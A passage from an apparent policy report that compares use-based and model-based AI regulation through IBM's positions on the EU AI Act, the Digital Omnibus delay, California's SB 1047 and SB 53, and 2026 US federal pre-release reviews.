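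A supporter of use-based regulation could reply that testing a model is also a use, and that the law could classify some tests as high-risk. This is reasonable, but the precautions would have to depend on what the model can do. For example, a strong model might need a great deal of isolation in a hacking test that a weak model could take with no special isolation. This nominally use-based rule would therefore work much like a rule on models.

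Under IBM's tenet that developers should be accountable, a developer could have to pay for damage its tests caused, but that may not be enough if the damage exceeds what the developer can afford.

### Duties short of a licence

None of this shows that developers should need permission to train or release a model. A law could require them to test for dangerous abilities, report the results or admit outside auditors, and still let them decide whether to release the model. According to Platformer, OpenAI was not legally required to publish as much detail as it did about the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. A law could make this logging and investigation compulsory without requiring a license for any model.

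Thomas's arguments apply to these duties very unevenly:

| Duty on the developer | Capture argument | Openness argument |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how it built and tested the model | Weak, though large companies could shape the forms | Supports the duty |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Moderate, since someone has to choose the tests | Supports the duty if the results are public |
| Admit outside auditors | Moderate, since auditors may depend on the companies they check | Supports the duty |
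| Get a licence before release | Strong, since a regulator can keep rivals out | Opposes the duty if it blocks open release |

Thomas's argument about economic growth is a weak objection to a requirement that causes almost no delay, such as writing a report alongside normal testing.

Thomas's belief in scrutiny is hard to reconcile with IBM's 2025 letter opposing compulsory third-party audits. An auditor with access to a closed model could provide some of the inspection he says critical technology needs. The case for openness is not a reason to oppose such audits, though IBM may have other reasons, such as cost or a shortage of qualified auditors. Joshua New's 2023 post was more favorable to a form of public oversight, recommending that governments help develop AI standards and keep safety research open.

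The lighter duties are least adequate for open-weight models. Suppose a regulator can act only after release, and learns three months later that a model gives serious help to attackers. The regulator can order the developer to withdraw a closed model, which limits the public's exposure to those three months, but it can't recall public weights that people have already downloaded. The power to block a release beforehand would therefore be most valuable for open-weight models, which is also where IBM least wants the government to have it.

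## What EU and US law regulate, and where IBM stood

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both uses and models but does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. IBM supported the rules on uses from the start and said much less in public about the rules on models. The United States has no general AI statute, but California has a law on frontier models, and in 2026 the federal government began reviewing some models before release. IBM's chief executive has said he can accept such reviews if they are quick.

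### The two layers of the EU AI Act

The first layer depends on use, as Kosinski, Scapicchio and Robertson (2024) explain in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union*, a guide for IBM. The Act bans a few practices, such as most emotion recognition at work. It treats others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. The provider of a chatbot only has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and the provider of a spam filter has almost no duties.

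For a high-risk use, the provider (roughly the developer) has to manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before the system goes into service. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs. A provider can avoid these duties if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. Software that sorts job applications by date might therefore be exempt, while software that predicts which applicants will make good hair stylists would not.

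The second layer applies to general-purpose AI models, whatever people use them for. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These harms include biological and chemical attacks, hacking and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

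The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a figure set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A floating point operation is one simple piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Engineers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. The table applies the rule to three invented models and to the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 3.0, which IBM released in 2024 after training it on about 12 trillion tokens. The last column uses the higher threshold that California later chose.

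| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Invented model A | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Invented model B | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented model C | 1.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

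Compute is only a proxy for danger, so the Act lets the Commission put a smaller model in the systemic-risk group because of its capabilities. The Commission must also update the compute threshold when changes in technology make it misleading.

Open-source models get some relief, which the AI Alliance has cited with approval. But developers of very large open-weight models must still meet the extra duties for systemic risk.

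Neither layer is a licensing regime. The closest thing to one is in the rules on uses, the layer IBM favors. A company can't put a high-risk hiring tool into service until it has been assessed, although for most of the listed uses the provider may do the assessment itself. The developer of a frontier model has to notify the Commission and take precautions, but needs no certificate before release.

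### What IBM said about each layer

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for models. In its submission on that draft, IBM welcomed a law that would regulate high-risk uses and "not the AI technology itself". It also proposed wording to protect suppliers of models. This wording would exclude general-purpose tools from the definition of an AI system, and companies that supplied "pre-trained models and data" would not count as providers. If a bank bought such a model and trained it to judge borrowers, the bank would take on the provider's duties. IBM openly acknowledged its own interest as a seller of such tools.

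IBM also objected to some of the rules on uses of AI. It opposed treating every use in human resources as high-risk and letting authorities demand source code. The final Act's exception for narrow procedural tasks partly addresses the first objection.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 EU lawmakers added the rules on models. IBM advised policymakers in general, not the EU's negotiators specifically, to keep the rules focused on deployers, even for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. It asked them to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks. The transparency IBM asked for is close to what the Act now requires for every general-purpose model. The Act's systemic-risk duties go well beyond that, because the developer has to look for dangers before any deployer has chosen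 a use.

On March 13, 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act, IBM (2024) applauded it in a press release. Montgomery called the Act "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and praised its risk-based approach. In IBM's *AI will change the world—the terms are up to us*, Ana Paula Assis, who runs IBM in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called it a "breakthrough". Neither mentioned the duties on models, and both promoted watsonx.governance, IBM's compliance software. Thomas also praised the risk-based approach in an April 2024 article, the only comment of his on the Act found for this report.

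That September, IBM's *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024) urged the EU to make the Act work in practice before adding more regulation. It also asked for companies such as IBM to be "closely associated" with work on the codes and guidelines. The main one for models is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out practical ways to comply with the second layer. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Kroet (2025) reported on August 1 that IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists IBM as a signatory. Meta, which launched the AI Alliance with IBM, is not on the list.

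The signature is weak evidence that IBM has come to favour model-based regulation, because the duties bind a provider whether or not it signs, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. IBM probably gave up less than OpenAI or Google did, because the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and a model like Granite 3.0 is far below the threshold.

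### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU delayed the duties for high-risk uses of AI with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. These duties had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Steptoe points out that the dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

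| Rules in the AI Act | Depend on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | Use | In force |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Use | In force since August 2026 |
| Duties for hiring, credit and other listed uses | Use | Start in December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | Use | Start in August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Model | In force since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

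For now, the EU's AI Act does close to the opposite of regulating only how AI is used. The Commission can demand access to one of the most advanced models, fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission says it will try talking to the developer first. A bank that uses the same model to score borrowers has no high-risk duties under the Act until the end of 2027, though it still has to obey data protection and consumer credit law.

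A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. A lending tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, while a better one launched a month later would have to comply.

The EU said the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Rules on uses need both, across many industries and 27 countries, while a single office at the Commission can supervise the few developers of the largest models. IBM had warned in its 2021 submission that training the assessors and finishing the standards would take more than 24 months.

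The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban doesn't fit neatly into either layer, because it depends on what a system can do as well as what it is for. A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended for this purpose, or by selling an ordinary image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it.

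### "Less regulation" in Washington

Thomas has said less about American law than about European law. In January 2025 the Futurum Group interviewers asked what he hoped for from the incoming Trump administration, mentioning AI, cryptocurrency and mergers. Speaking of business generally, he said he was most hopeful about "less regulation, meaning a business-friendly environment", in which companies could grow, create jobs and buy other companies.

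That October, in Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, Krishna said IBM had been calling for federal AI legislation, and he was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to halt state AI laws had failed. When the reporters asked what the federal rules should be, he named no new ones and said that existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and financial protection would catch anyone who tried to "purposefully misuse" AI.

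Those laws are useful against a fraudster but less so when nobody means any harm, such as when 1,000 lenders unknowingly share a flawed model. Krishna's regret about the Cruz proposal is also awkward for IBM's policy, because a broad halt to state laws would have affected rules on uses as well as models. For example, Colorado had passed a law in 2024 on AI in high-risk decisions such as hiring and lending, the kind of subject IBM thinks the law should address. IBM can reasonably say it wants one national rule instead of fifty state ones, but Congress has not written one.

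### California's two bills

The most extensive American debate over whether to regulate AI uses or models took place in California. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train to write and follow a safety protocol. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties, and a nine-member board would have had an oversight role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

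An analysis for the California State Assembly correctly said the bill created no licensing regime. Developers would have assessed the risks themselves, and the bill would have barred them from releasing a model only if there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed the bill. They argued that it regulated how companies develop models when it should have regulated the harm people do with them. Opponents told Fortune (2024) that developers feared liability for whatever their customers did with a model. Wiener called it "a light touch, basic safety bill".

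Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made a more technical objection in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. A company like OpenAI sells a system with many parts, so it could avoid a limit on training compute by linking several smaller models or by using more compute when the system runs. Open-source developers usually release just the model, so they can't do the same. Lambert wanted the law to hold developers responsible only for known harms that come from the model itself, and otherwise to regulate the systems that deploy it. His objection is strong against a fixed compute threshold but weaker against a duty to test for dangerous abilities, because a regulator could require companies to test the whole system, however they built it.

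The AI Alliance represented IBM's side of the debate. In a public statement, it said the bill placed "undue burdens" on open-source development and would make startups more dependent on proprietary systems, and it favoured a veto. The Alliance was speaking for a large group of members, and no separate IBM statement on the bill has turned up.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is very close to IBM's argument about restaurants and credit.

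That was a poor description of the bill's purpose, however. Wiener's bill placed its duties on the developer, which would have met them for the model as a whole, and a restaurant using the model would not have had to write a safety protocol. The bill also aimed to prevent disasters, such as an attack on the power grid, that a criminal could cause with a model nobody had deployed in a high-risk setting.

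Newsom's other main objection does not support IBM's position. He warned that the bill would miss smaller, specialised models that might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so. A legislator could fix that with a better test of what models can do, but the law would still regulate models. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that "safety protocols must be adopted".

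After the veto, a working group that Newsom had convened drafted a report on frontier models. The AI Alliance told the group that the biggest unknown was the risk from downstream use and that developers should not have to "micromanage" what deployers do, and it recommended using existing laws where possible.

The legislature then passed another bill on models, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Late amendments softened the bill, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Developers must send the state confidential summaries of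 those assessments, so the law covers models before anyone outside the company deploys them.

Anthropic supported SB 53. BSA, a software trade group that lists IBM as a member, opposed it in a letter that called it "extremely prescriptive and complex." The letter is poor evidence of IBM's own view, since OpenAI and Microsoft are members too and companies often disagree with their trade groups.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not distinguish between a model used by a bank and one used by a restaurant. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, so that was probably not his decisive objection. He could probably accept a rule on models once it mostly required disclosure. IBM has accepted disclosure duties for developers since at least 2023, so SB 53 is closer to IBM's policy than the trade group's language suggests.

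### Federal review in 2026

The federal government went further than California without a new statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

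That seems right for any developer that expects an export order if it refuses to cooperate. It is also a poor kind of licensing, because outsiders can't easily check whether it favours particular companies. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Thomas described the danger of favouritism with his story about the railroads, but their regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, at least published its decisions.

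The export order is also uncomfortable for IBM because the Commerce Department used export controls, which IBM had supported for hardware but not for model weights, to take models off the market.

Later measures rely on promises. On September 29 President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for AI of all kinds. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

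IBM is not one of the six. In its 2025 letter it opposed compulsory outside audits, but these are voluntary, so it could support them without contradicting itself. No reaction has turned up from IBM or Thomas to the June order, the action against Anthropic or the accord.

The nearest thing is an interview Krishna gave to Fox Business in 2026, as the government was examining AI models for national security risks. He said that the process "serves everybody very well" if officials reached their judgment "within a few days or a few weeks", but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the United States in the AI race.

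This is far from his 2023 tenets, which flatly opposed a licensing regime. His new condition is about speed, and it answers the economic objection. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, a three-week delay leaves GDP about 0.03 percent lower. On the same assumption, even the full 30 days in the June order would lower GDP very little.

Krishna may have had in mind a review that only advises the developer, which would be consistent with his earlier position. He did not say what should happen if the government decided against a release. OpenAI could respond to official concern by limiting who got GPT-5.6 at first. A developer can't limit access that way with an open-weight release, so a refusal would keep the model off the market however quickly it came.
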